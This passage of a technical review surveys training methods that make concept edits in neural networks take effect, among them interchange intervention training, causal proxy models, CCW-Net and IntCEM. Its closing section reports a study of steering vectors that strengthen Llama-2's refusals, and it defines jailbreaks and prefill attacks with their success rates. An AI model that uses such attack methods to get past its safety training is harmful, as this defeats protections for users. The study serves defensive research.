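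However, the comparison favours IIT, because the test swaps the same activations that IIT trained. The augmented network's training didn't require it to store the relation there. It might compute the relation somewhere else, or spread it over several words, and a search for a better alignment could then give it a higher score. The result shows that IIT puts a variable where the researcher wants it, which reliable edits need, but not that the augmented network lacks the variable.

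### Letters inside word pieces

Most language models receive text as word pieces rather than individual letters. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used IIT to teach T5-small, a small language model, which letters its word pieces contain. For each word piece, they reserved 16 activations for each of up to 16 letters and left the other 256 free. One causal model reverses strings, so copying the first letter of "def" into the last position of "abc" should change its output from "cba" to "dba".

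Huang and colleagues then edited concepts in the trained model directly. They averaged the activations for each letter over 2,000 training examples. When an input contained an unfamiliar word piece, they replaced it with familiar ones and overwrote the letter slots with the averages for the correct letters. This method requires knowing where the model represents each letter, but it needs no source input, probe or search.

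| Task, with unfamiliar word pieces | T5-small | With IIT and letter edits | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 0.25% | 28.01% | 99.09% |
| Unscrambling a word | 2.91% | 72.63% | 74.71% |
| Correcting a spelling | 63.21% | 63.91% | 80.08% |
| Finding a hidden word | 24.07% | 61.27% | 68.62% |

ByT5, a comparable model that reads text one byte at a time, did better on all four tasks. But when spelling correction depended on the surrounding sentence, T5-small reached 46.55% with IIT and 36.59% without it, compared with 33.66% for ByT5. Keeping the original architecture was worthwhile when the task also required knowledge of words.

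IIT has since become a standard tool. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), an open-source library for editing activations, includes it as a training mode. *CAuSE* (2025), which explains the decisions of multimodal classifiers in words, uses an IIT loss.

### How IIT compares with fine-tuning for intervenability

Both methods edit a representation during training and correct the resulting prediction, but they get the edit and the right answer from different sources.

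| | Fine-tuning for intervenability (β = 1) | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Search for a z′ that satisfies a probe | Copy activations from a source input |
| Right answer after the edit | The input's own label | The causal model's output |
| Layers trained | Only those after the edit | Those before and after the edit |
| Location of the concept | Wherever the probe finds it | Chosen by the researcher before training |
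| Extra information needed | A small set with concept labels | A causal model and the values of its variables |

IIT suits counterfactual edits better because the causal model supplies the changed answer. It can also improve a poor encoding of a concept because it trains the early layers, which Laguna and colleagues freeze.

A drawback of IIT is that someone must specify a causal model of how the findings combine before training starts, and the doctor may not know this exactly. If the rule "any finding means abnormal" is too crude, training will push the network towards it, even where the network had learned something better from the data. Huang and colleagues warn that the network is likely to amplify biases in the causal model. A second neural network can take the causal model's place, as in *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021).

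IIT also needs more concept labels than you might expect from the causal model's simple rules. Computing the right answer after a swap requires knowing whether the source has fluid and which findings the base has. In all three of the 2022 experiments, the researchers had the concept values for the training data, either from digit labels or by computing them from the text or the grid. A hospital would need radiologists' labels for every image it used in a swap.

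Neither paper compares the two methods on the same task. Interchange intervention training succeeded on tasks with exact rules, while fine-tuning for intervenability worked on photographs and X-rays with imperfect labels, so their scores don't show which method makes edits more reliable.

### Choosing where to put a variable

In IIT, the researcher chooses the alignment, and a poor choice can ruin the result. On the digit task, Geiger and colleagues found that each variable had to be directly above its digit in the image, and that layers closer to the output did not work. On ReaSCAN, the choice of alignment substantially affected both performance and generalisation. How they paired bases with sources also mattered. But Muratore and Mathis found that carefully chosen pairs did little by themselves to help locate variables in a frozen network, so the importance of pairing may be specific to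 training.

The best layer seems to depend on the variable. Huang and colleagues recommend early layers for letters when the rest of the task depends on which letters they are, and say that the layer matters less for purely mechanical tasks such as reversing a string. The verb-phrase relation in MQNLI needed layer 6 or later. These results are compatible if the layer has to be late enough for the network to have computed the variable and early enough for the remaining layers to use it. BERT has to combine several words before it can represent a relation between phrases, while a letter is available almost immediately.

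A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where a model uses information. Wu and colleagues searched the language model Pythia-6.9B for the information that determines whether "he" or "she" follows a name. A linear probe was 100% accurate at almost every layer and word position. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from the effects of swaps, found far fewer places where swapping changed the pronoun correctly.

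That search uses the IIT loss on a frozen network. Geiger and colleagues developed the search partly because testing every possible alignment by hand takes too much computation and assumes that each variable has its own neurons. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends it to learn how many dimensions a variable occupies, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

Even so, a researcher may have to run the search separately at many places in the network. Chang and colleagues narrow down the candidates first. They record how swapping each causal variable changes the correct output and how swapping each candidate part changes the network's output, then match the variables to the parts with the most similar effects. The guided search was about as accurate as a full search and ran about 3.6 times faster on binary addition and 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions. Researchers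 could also use this method to choose a starting location for IIT, but Chang and colleagues tested it only on already trained networks.

An overly flexible search can find a meaningless alignment. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some nonlinear transformation will align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, such transformations gave 100% interchange accuracy on a language task even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. IIT with a fixed set of activations avoids this problem because the alignment is set before training and only the network changes. Combining IIT with a flexible nonlinear alignment would remove that protection, since a high score could then come from the transformation instead of the network.

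## Can interchange intervention training work without a complete causal model?

Interchange intervention training (IIT) needs the right answer for every swap. A short program can supply it for following a pointer or reversing a string, but nobody can write a program that works out a diner's star rating from a restaurant review. Researchers have tried three substitutes: pairs of texts that differ in one concept, a second neural network, and a simulator built on medical knowledge. Any of these can give wrong answers, which the network then learns.

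### Reviews that differ in one concept

Suppose a diner writes that the lobster and decor were excellent but the waiter was rude. To train on a swap that changes the service from bad to good, a researcher only needs to know what the classifier would predict if the same diner had praised the waiter. Someone can rewrite the review that way, so the researcher doesn't need to know how food and service combine into a rating.

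Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected such rewrites in *CEBaB*. They asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned and leaving everything else alone. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it a star rating. The majority label for the edited concept matched the intended one in 99% of edits. But the labels cover only those four concepts, so they can't show whether an editor who made the description of the service positive also made the whole review warmer.

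Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used these pairs to train an editable copy of a sentiment classifier. The original stays frozen, and the copy starts from its weights. In the version trained by swaps, each step uses three texts:

- the base review, in which the waiter is rude
- the edited review, which is the same except that the waiter is friendly
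- a source, which can be any training review with good service.

The program runs the original classifier on the edited review to get the target. It then runs the copy on the base review, but replaces the activations reserved for service with those from the source. The loss for the swap is

cross-entropy( original(edited review), copy(base review, service activations from source) ).

In this step, the copy receives information about the good service only through the swapped activations, so it has to store information about service there. The full objective adds a loss for matching the original model on unedited reviews and another for predicting each concept from its own activations. The swap loss has three times the weight of either of the other two.

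Wu and colleagues reserved 192 of the first token's 768 activations for each of four concepts, in the tenth of BERT's twelve layers. The concepts take up all 768 activations, but other information can still reach the output through the other tokens.

To change a concept at test time, the program picks a training review with the desired value, copies that concept's activations from it into the current review's representation, and runs the remaining layers. This requires no edited text and no search for a z′. The program can pick the training review by a human label or by a probe's prediction, with similar results.

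### How well do the edits predict the original's behaviour?

The test compares a concept's actual effect with its estimated effect. The actual effect is the original model's output on the edited review minus its output on the base review. The estimated effect is the copy's output after the swap minus the original model's output on the base review. The *concept-effect error* is the distance between the two effects, averaged over pairs not used in training.

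For example, suppose the original gives the five star ratings probabilities of (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0) for the base review and (0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for the edited one. After the swap, the copy gives (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The estimated effect has the right direction but half the right size, so the cosine distance is 0 and the Euclidean distance is 0.32. A third measure, which compares only the sizes of the effects, is also 0.32.

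Both effects subtract the original's output on the base review, so it cancels out of the Euclidean distance between them. That leaves the gap between the original's output on the edited review and the copy's output after the swap, which the swap loss trains the copy to reduce. The base review's output doesn't cancel out of the cosine distance, so that distance can be misleading. For BERT, the output on a randomly chosen review gives a cosine distance of 0.53, better than the 0.59 of the best earlier method, because both effects subtract the same output.

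The table therefore shows Euclidean errors, where lower is better. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, GPT-2 is a language model from 2019, and the LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network. In the last two columns, the program used a probe's output to pick sources.

| Classifier | Original, same swaps | Best earlier method | Copy, sampled pairs | Copy, human-edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
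| RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The same swaps nearly always fail in the original BERT. Its error in the size of the effect is 0.76, almost as large as its total error, so the swaps must have barely changed the output. Training the copy nearly halves the total error.

The earlier methods did not train on edited reviews, which makes the comparison uneven. Wu and colleagues gave the extra data to one of them, which predicts the four concepts and then maps them to the original's output with logistic regression. Its error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73, but that method may be too simple to benefit from more data. Removing the swap loss from the copy's training is a more direct test, and it raised the copy's error to 0.79. Removing the probe loss instead raised it by only 0.02.

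Two alternatives did about as well without any swaps. One is a version of the copy that reads a special token after the review, meaning, for example, "service: positive". Its error for BERT was 0.45, the same as for the swap-trained copy with sources picked by human labels. The other is to have GPT-3 rewrite the review and then run the original classifier on the new text. With human-edited examples in the prompt, the errors were 0.48 for RoBERTa, 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM. Someone who only wants to know how a text classifier would react to better service could therefore ask a language model for a rewrite, and today's models would probably do this better than GPT-3. People train on swaps to get a place inside the network where a user can change the concept.

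The activations assigned to a concept also contain other information. Wu and colleagues traced which words influenced the output through each concept's activations. The word "loud" mattered most for noise, as it should, but "delicious" wrongly contributed through service. In another test, setting food to "unmentioned" weakened the correlation between food and the predicted rating by 57.5%, but it also changed the correlations for the other concepts.

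The copy classified unedited reviews about as well as the original. Its macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is averaged over the five ratings, was 0.69 for BERT, compared with 0.70 for the original. The scores were 0.71 and 0.70 for RoBERTa, 0.68 and 0.65 for GPT-2, and 0.59 and 0.60 for the LSTM. These results may be slightly inflated, because Wu and colleagues chose the layer and the number of activations using test-set scores.

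### Approximate pairs

Few datasets come with thousands of human edits. Wu and colleagues also tried *sampled pairs*, in which the "edited" review is a different real review with the same labels for three concepts and the desired value for the fourth. Sampling gave 74,574 training pairs, compared with 19,684 from human edits, but it reduced error relative to the untrained original by only about half as much.

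A likely reason is that two diners' reviews differ in much more than the service. One may call the lobster "good" and the other "the best of my life", although both have the label "food: positive". The targets therefore vary with information that the copy doesn't receive. Predicting the average target then minimises cross-entropy, so the copy learns how service affects a typical review with those labels and loses some of the detail specific to this one.

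More pairs would reduce the random part of this error, but not the part caused by attributes that tend to accompany the concept. If restaurants with good service also tend to be expensive, and diners complain about the price, the copy will learn to attribute part of the effect of price to service. Human editors can introduce similar errors, but they have fewer chances to do so because they start from the same text.

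Sampling would be the more realistic option for chest X-rays, since nobody can take a second image of the same patient with only the fluid removed. A hospital could pair images that match on twelve findings and differ on a thirteenth. The match would be rough, because two patients with the same labels can still have very different lungs. Even when Wu and colleagues trained the sampled version, they used a development set of human-edited pairs to decide when to stop.

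### Learning the original's mistakes

The targets come from the original classifier, so the copy also learns that classifier's mistakes. Abraham and colleagues found that changing service from negative to positive raised the crowdworkers' average rating by 0.98 stars but BERT's predicted rating by 1.42 stars. A copy trained on BERT's outputs would also learn to overestimate the effect. Researchers want this when they are explaining the classifier, but for more accurate predictions, the crowdworkers' ratings of the edited reviews would be better targets.

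The choice of target matters even more for corrections. Suppose the original model fails to detect fluid in an X-ray and predicts "normal". When a doctor corrects the fluid concept, the image doesn't change, so the original's output on the "edited" image is still "normal". In some of the sampled training pairs, the base and edited reviews are likewise identical, and the copy learns to keep the original's prediction after the swap. If the original got the concept wrong in that review, this trains the copy to keep its prediction when a valid correction is made.

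Causal proxy models are therefore better suited to counterfactual edits than to corrections. A researcher could combine them with fine-tuning for intervenability by using the true label for corrections and the label of an edited input for counterfactual edits.

### Another network as the causal model

A neural network can serve as the causal model, because a program can run the same swap in two networks and compare the results. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* used this method to train a small "student" network from a larger "teacher". The researchers matched groups of neurons in the student to groups in the teacher. For each pair of texts, they swapped activations in both networks and trained the student to match the teacher's output after the swap. They added this loss to three ordinary ones, including the loss for predicting hidden words. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable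 Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) reports, in a summary of earlier work, that the swaps improved the student's prediction of hidden words and its scores on three language benchmarks.

This method needs no concept labels, since the teacher can supply the answer for any swap. But the matched groups of neurons aren't labeled with concepts either, so the training doesn't give the user a way to set "service" in either network. If the teacher relies on a misleading cue, the student learns to respond to swaps as though the cue were valid.

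*CAuSE* applies the idea to explaining a frozen classifier that takes an image and a text, such as a detector of offensive memes. GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal representation and writes an explanation. Another module converts GPT-2's output scores into a vector, and a second classification head predicts the original classifier's class from that vector. Each training step swaps a random 20% of the neurons in both heads, and the second head learns to match the output of the classifier's own head. A further loss keeps the two heads' weights similar.

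The main test changes the classifier's representation until its prediction changes, then checks whether the explanation names the new class. The score also accounts for how often GPT-2 produces a usable explanation. Across four classifiers and three datasets, adding the swap and weight losses gave the best score in 10 of 12 cases. The gains varied a lot. One classifier's score on visual questions rose from 9.9 to 40.2, while another's score on memes rose only from 65.6 to 66.0. Each result comes from a single random seed. The comparison adds both losses at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the swaps.

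Here the swap targets are exact, because the classifier being explained supplies them. The wording of the explanations is less reliable. GPT-2 learns it from explanations written by humans or, for memes, by GPT-4o. When one classifier was asked whether a picture showed a storm, it answered "yes", and the generated explanation was "yes because it is black and white". This explanation may reveal a real shortcut in the classifier. But the second head takes GPT-2's numerical scores as input rather than the finished sentence, and those scores can indicate the right class even if the stated reason is wrong.

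The paper proves that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the language model and the module after it reproduce the classifier's representation exactly. The paper derives this property only for an idealised network with two neurons. As in causal distillation, the swapped neurons don't correspond to named concepts, so a user can't edit a concept in either the classifier or the explainer.

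### A simulator of blood glucose

In some fields, experts have already written a causal model. Esponera and Cinà's causal model for predicting blood glucose in type 1 diabetes was an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some preclinical tests of insulin treatments. The model's equations describe how 13 quantities change over time, including glucose in the stomach, insulin in the liver, and glucose under the skin.

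The neural network has one module for each quantity, and the modules are connected in the same way as the equations. The network receives 20 numbers about a patient, including glucose readings before breakfast, the carbohydrates in the meal and the insulin dose. It predicts glucose 30, 45, 60 or 120 minutes later. During training, a program swaps one quantity between two patients, and the simulator supplies the resulting glucose level. The loss on these swaps has a weight of 0.75, and the ordinary loss 0.25.

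The simulator calculates glucose in many small time steps, while the network takes a single step. Esponera and Cinà compressed time in the causal model to match the network. This created two loops, one between glucose in the blood and in other tissues, and the other between insulin in the blood and in the liver. They broke the loops by deleting some terms from the equations.

They used 160 generated patients for training, 40 for validation, and the simulator's own 30 virtual patients for testing. The table shows the mean squared error in (mg/dL)² over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

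| Minutes after the meal | With IIT | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 256 (64) | 301 (118) |
| 45 | 539 (133) | 560 (126) |
| 60 | 885 (175) | 981 (327) |
| 120 | 643 (86) | 705 (203) |

IIT had the lower average error at every horizon, but the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. At 30 minutes, the typical error was about 16 mg/dL instead of 17. The clearer benefit is consistency, since the standard deviation roughly halved at three of the four horizons.

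The results were less consistent when Esponera and Cinà restored the deleted terms and tried four network designs. IIT gave a higher average error than standard training in 4 of the 16 combinations of design and horizon. With IIT, a design without connections between modules had lower average errors than the one that followed the equations, even though the unconnected design's predictions at 120 minutes were nearly the same for everyone. This comparison doesn't support the idea that copying the causal structure makes predictions more accurate.

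The network also did worse than most of the published models it was compared with. At 60 minutes, its squared error was 1,340, and its average over ten runs was higher, at 1,563. A 2019 model by Liu and colleagues that also uses knowledge of glucose and insulin had an error of 509, and a 2020 model by Karim and colleagues had an error of 496, but the first was tested on only 10 of the 30 virtual patients and the second on only one. A 2023 meta-analysis of models without such knowledge found an error of 901.

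Esponera and Cinà's simulator is known to predict a frequency of dangerously low glucose that does not fully match clinical trials, and IIT can pass this error on to the network. Deleting the feedback terms added another error, although they report that the resulting changes in glucose stayed within clinically safe limits. The same simulator produced the test answers, so a network that had learned its mistakes perfectly would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't show how much such errors would harm real patients.

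Unlike the other substitutes, the simulator gives every module a medical meaning from the start. There is no older network to copy or explain, so users can edit the same network that makes the predictions. For example, a user could replace one patient's liver insulin with another's and see how the prediction changes. The swap losses are only weak evidence that this would work. At 30 minutes, 9 of the 12 modules with reported results had the same loss to two decimal places, possibly because swapping most of these quantities hardly affects glucose.

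### Editing a copy instead of the original

Wu and colleagues' method makes only a copy of the original model editable. If a hospital kept its original X-ray classifier and gave a doctor a copy to edit, the edited copy would predict how the original would respond to a different image. The doctor could use these predictions to look for unwanted sensitivities in the original, but her edits would not change its diagnosis.

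Successful edits to the copy would also not show that the original stores fluid in the same place, or in any one place. The swaps worked in the copies of the sentiment classifiers but not in the originals, because training had reorganised the copies' activations. An explanation based on the copy is therefore evidence about how the original's output depends on concepts in the input, but not about how the original computes that output.

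The doctor's edits would affect diagnoses only if the hospital replaced the original model with the copy. Edits inside the copy would then need to predict the copy's own output, not the original's. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing the copy's predictions after internal edits with its predictions for the edited reviews. Compared with predicting the original's output, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.38 for BERT, and it also fell for the other three classifiers.

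The hospital would still have to validate the replacement as a new classifier. Two networks with the same macro-F1 can make mistakes on different patients, and performance on a rare finding could change more than the average does. Fine-tuning for intervenability raises the same problem because it also changes the network that makes the predictions. Wu and colleagues' loss for matching the original network on unedited inputs could help there too, by restoring some of the protection missing at β = 1. It needs no labels, so a hospital could apply it to every image in its archive.

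A hospital that can't alter its classifier could keep the early layers frozen and add new concept and output layers. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a wrapper. But the final prediction then comes from the new layers, so the doctor is again editing a replacement for the original classifier.

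## What other training objectives make concept edits take effect?

Fine-tuning for intervenability rewards correct predictions after a concept is corrected, and interchange intervention training rewards agreement with a causal model after activations are swapped between inputs. Other objectives include giving absent concepts no influence and keeping ordinary outputs the same after an edit. Only some of these objectives make a network respond better to a user's corrections.

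### A wrapper with a vector for each concept

Rountree and colleagues' wrapper, CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network), keeps the early layers h frozen and feeds z into a new concept encoder. CCW-Net can represent each concept with a vector of, for example, 16 numbers, whereas a post hoc CBM uses a single number. The vector's magnitude, always below 1, indicates whether the concept is present. Its direction can carry further detail, such as how sharp a left turn is.

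A new head computes the output from these vectors alone. It uses attention, which takes a weighted average of the vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors. A user can remove a concept by setting its vector to zero, since a zero vector adds nothing to the average. But a zero vector still takes up some of the attention weight, so removing one concept also rescales the contributions of all the others.

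Two ordinary losses train the wrapper to produce the right output and to match vector lengths to concept labels. Rountree and colleagues then add three *alignment losses*, which compare the head's output before and after changes to the concept vectors. Let m be the full set of concept vectors, head(m) the output, and head(0) the output when every vector is zero. The change from switching on concept j alone is

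Δⱼ = head(only mⱼ) − head(0).

The *necessity* loss penalises any influence from concepts that the labels mark as absent:

necessity loss = sum over absent j of ‖head(m with mⱼ replaced by m̃ⱼ) − head(m)‖².

Here m̃ⱼ is a vector that concept j might have had if it had been present in the same input. No real input provides this vector, so Rountree and colleagues generate it with a *normalising flow*, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the flow can also calculate how probable any vector is, and training makes the encoder's actual vectors as probable as possible. Each concept has its own flow, which receives the input and the concept's label. To get m̃ⱼ, the program flips the label from "absent" to "present" and draws a sample. These samples are extrapolations, because the flow is fitted only to inputs with their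 correct labels.

The *sufficiency* loss requires the present concepts, measured one at a time, to add up to the correct output y:

sufficiency loss = ‖head(0) + sum over present j of Δⱼ − y‖².

The *independence* loss requires the separate contributions of all the concepts to add up to their joint effect:

independence loss = ‖head(m) − head(0) − sum over all j of Δⱼ‖².

An optional fourth loss penalises any concept that is present but contributes less than an equal share, since one concept could otherwise account for the whole output. Each alignment loss has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the ordinary task loss.

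### Do concepts add up?

Many rules are not additive. Suppose an X-ray is abnormal if it shows any finding, and the head should output 0 for "normal" and 1 for "abnormal". Fluid or a fracture alone raises the output by 1, but both together raise it by only 1. The separate contributions add up to 2, so the independence loss for an image with both is (1 − 2)² = 1.

The encoder can avoid this penalty without changing the rule. It computes every vector from the whole image, so when an image shows both findings, it can give each a vector that contributes 0.5. The sufficiency and independence losses are then zero. But if the doctor decides that the fracture is an artefact and removes it, the fluid vector still contributes only 0.5, and the output is halfway between "normal" and "abnormal". This happens because the encoder now handles the interaction between the findings, and her edit doesn't change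 what the encoder computed.

Assuming that concepts' effects add up is safer when the concepts affect separate parts of the output, or when only one can be present at a time. If findings interact, an objective that enforces additivity may produce simple explanations of unedited images but wrong predictions after edits.

### Adding a concept is harder than removing one

The necessity loss makes sense for explanations, because a concept reported as absent shouldn't influence the output, but it can harm edits. If the doctor sets fluid to "present" for a clear lung, the prediction should become "abnormal", but the necessity loss trains the head to keep predicting "normal". Fine-tuning for intervenability would have the same problem if it used counterfactual values.

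Corrections that add a missed concept may also be less effective. If the encoder fails to detect fluid, the doctor has to supply a whole vector, because a present concept has a direction as well as a length. The flow could generate one, but the necessity loss has trained the head to ignore such vectors in images without fluid.

Removing a concept that the encoder wrongly reports is more promising. If contributions are additive, the sufficiency loss equals the error that remains after zeroing every concept the labels mark as absent, so minimizing it trains the network to give the right answer after this kind of correction. Rountree and colleagues measured how much of the output each concept accounts for, but didn't test how well either kind of correction improves predictions.

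### What the alignment losses achieved

In one task, a simulated aircraft follows another through a series of manoeuvres. The concepts are lead pursuit (pointing the nose ahead of the other aircraft), lag pursuit (pointing it behind), climb and dive. Exactly two apply at any moment. In the other task, CarRacing, a network drives a car around a track using images, and the concepts are straight, left and right.

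To measure each concept's effect, Rountree and colleagues took similar test inputs whose labels differ by one swap, such as "dive" for "climb". They exchanged the concept vectors group by group and recorded how far the output moved. The table shows the share of this movement that came from present concepts, along with the mean squared error of the actions. CW-Net is an earlier wrapper with one number per concept and no alignment losses. The CarRacing rows with 16 numbers also use a wider encoder.

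| Task | Network | Share from present concepts | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CW-Net | 50.0% | 0.122 |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net without alignment losses | 88.1% | 0.124 |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 94.5% | 0.125 |
| CarRacing | CW-Net | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| CarRacing, 1 number per concept | CCW-Net without alignment losses | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
| CarRacing, 1 number per concept | CCW-Net | 89.8% | 0.0419 |
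| CarRacing, 16 numbers per concept | CCW-Net without alignment losses | 63.5% | 0.0032 |
| CarRacing, 16 numbers per concept | CCW-Net | 75.3% | 0.0025 |

Most of the improvement over CW-Net comes from the architecture. The alignment losses added 6 percentage points on the aircraft task and 12 in CarRacing with 16 numbers per concept. With one number per concept, they added only 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The independence loss alone had almost no effect in CarRacing (63.9%, compared with 63.5% without any alignment losses), as one would expect when only one concept is present at a time.

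The alignment losses barely affected task performance in CCW-Net, but the narrow concept layer reduced it much more. With one number per concept, the error in CarRacing was 28 times CW-Net's, although Rountree and colleagues report that both networks could still complete the task. Using 16 numbers removed most of that error but also lowered the share from present concepts.

The same losses don't transfer well to the older architecture, CW-Net. Adding them on the aircraft task raised the share only from 50.0% to 51.7% and nearly doubled the task error, from 0.122 to 0.233.

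The share is also an imperfect guide to how edits will work. On the aircraft task, a concept's effect is calculated from comparisons in which its own label stays the same. For example, the effect of lead pursuit reflects how far its vector moves the controls when "climb" becomes "dive". A high share therefore means that absent concepts have little influence, but not that switching from lead to lag pursuit produces the right action. It could even reward a lead-pursuit vector that contains information about climbing.

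The best evidence for the alignment losses comes from a test with a placebo concept, which should have no effect. On the aircraft task, the placebo accounted for 98.2% of the effect without the alignment losses and 28.2% with them, which is a large improvement but still well above zero.

Wrong concept labels did more damage than missing ones. With the wider encoder, labelling only 10% of the aircraft data lowered the share from 97.3% to 93.3%. Corrupting 10% of the labels lowered it to 71.6%, even though the encoder still predicted the concepts about as accurately. This matters for X-rays, where labels taken from radiologists' reports contain errors.

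On the bird photographs, Rountree and colleagues compared only architectures, without any alignment losses. Concepts that were present accounted for 91.3% of the effect in CCW-Net and 41.6% in a concept bottleneck model. Part of this gap may be because the loss for matching concept labels had a weight of 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the bottleneck model. About 80% of the test images had also been used to fine-tune the frozen network.

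### Practising corrections during training

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues trained a network called IntCEM on corrections in *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), before Laguna and colleagues extended the idea to black boxes. IntCEM is a *concept embedding model*, which computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability. A correction sets that probability to 0 or 1, so the later layers receive only one of the two vectors.

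An earlier method, RandInt, corrected random concepts during training. It penalised a wrong prediction equally however many concepts it had corrected, so the network had no particular reason to improve as it received more help. IntCEM starts each training step with about a quarter of the concepts already corrected, makes up to six more corrections, and uses the loss

(loss before + γ^T × loss after) / (1 + γ^T),

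where T is the number of further corrections and γ is usually 1.1. The loss after the corrections gets 52% of the weight for one correction and 64% for six. This resembles the combined intervenability objective with β between 0.52 and 0.64, except that the "before" state already includes some corrections.

IntCEM also trains a small network to choose which concept the user should correct next. During training, a program with access to the true labels tries each possible correction and finds the one that most increases the probability of the right class. The network learns to predict that choice from the current concept vectors, so at test time it can select a useful concept without access to any true values. A third loss trains the concept predictions.

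Without corrections, the best IntCEM classified 78.0% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model. On a dataset of celebrity faces, IntCEM scored 38.1% and the ordinary model 31.0%. Corrections helped IntCEM more than the ordinary model on all five tasks. On birds and faces, IntCEM with enough randomly chosen corrections outperformed the ordinary model even when the ordinary model's corrections were chosen using the true labels. The small loss of accuracy on birds suggests that a network can be made to respond to corrections without the noticeable loss caused by fine-tuning at β = 1, although IntCEM trained the whole network with far more concept labels.

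IntCEM has drawbacks that are less obvious from its accuracy figures. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in its concept vectors than in those of the other models, so part of its response to a correction may depend on information beyond the named concept. IntCEM also responded more strongly to wrong corrections. All the corrections in training are true, so the network isn't trained to resist wrong ones. A doctor who misreads an X-ray and enters a wrong correction could do more harm with a more responsive network.

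### Letting one correction update related concepts

In a post hoc stochastic CBM, Hoffmann and colleagues treat the concepts' *logits* (log-odds) as jointly normally distributed. The existing CBM supplies the average logits, and the added module supplies their variances and covariances. For two concepts, correcting A changes the average logit of B by

covariance of A and B / variance of A × (corrected logit of A − predicted logit of A).

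Suppose the model gives pneumonia a logit of −1 (27%) and opacity a logit of −0.5 (38%), with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. The doctor corrects pneumonia to 95%, a logit of 2.94. The logit of opacity then rises by 0.6 × 3.94 = 2.37, to 1.87 (87%). This one correction updates two inputs to the final layers without changing the layers.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained the module either on ordinary predictions or on predictions after random corrections. For the second version, they corrected 20 random sets of concepts per photograph in each pass through the data, with a fifth of the concepts in each set, and averaged the losses. They summarised the intervention curves by the area under them, where 1 is perfect.

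| Model | Bird accuracy, no corrections | Area, most uncertain first | Area, random order | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 0.893 | 2.0 hours |
| With the module | 68.4% | 0.968 | 0.908 | 12 minutes |
| With the module, trained on corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 0.885 | 3.9 hours |

(The times for the last two models exclude training the original CBM.)

Training on corrections helped only slightly when the user corrected the most uncertain concepts first, and the model did worse than the plain CBM when the order was random. One possible reason is that training always corrected the same number of concepts, while the curves cover every number from none to all.

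The model trained on corrections was also more sensitive to how edits were made. In training, a correction set a concept's probability very close to 0 or 1. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead set it to the 5th or 95th percentile of the model's own predictions, the area for uncertain-first corrections fell from 0.971 to 0.904. For the model trained without corrections, it fell only from 0.968 to 0.967. This supports the concern that fine-tuning for intervenability may teach a network to respond to only one kind of edit.

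All these results come from the bird photographs, where images of the same species share concept labels, so the concepts are unusually easy to infer from one another. The update may help less on X-rays, where findings vary more from patient to patient. Switching the module off restores the original CBM's predictions exactly, so a hospital could keep an approved model for unedited images and use the module only when a doctor makes a correction.

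### Keeping ordinary outputs the same

An edit strong enough to take effect can still damage the model's other behavior. Language models are often edited with a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the activations, for example to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. The same vector can worsen its answers to harmless questions. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduced *KL-then-steer* to reduce this damage.

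The method fine-tunes the model on ordinary requests while adding random steering vectors of varying strength. The loss uses KL divergence to measure how much the steered model's next-word probabilities differ from those of the original, unsteered model. One in eight training batches has no steering, which helps preserve the model's normal behaviour. This loss penalises any change in the predictions, unlike fine-tuning for intervenability, which rewards useful changes after an edit.

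This training works because it uses ordinary requests, while steering is meant for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model learns to ignore steering on inputs like those in training but still responds to it on unfamiliar ones. If it learned to ignore steering on every input, steering would be useless. A similar loss could teach an X-ray network to ignore edits to irrelevant concepts, such as a necklace, but someone would have to keep cases where the edit should matter out of the training data, or the network would learn to ignore it there too.

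Stickland and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. MT-Bench measures general ability by having GPT-4 grade answers to 80 multi-part questions.

| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
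| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
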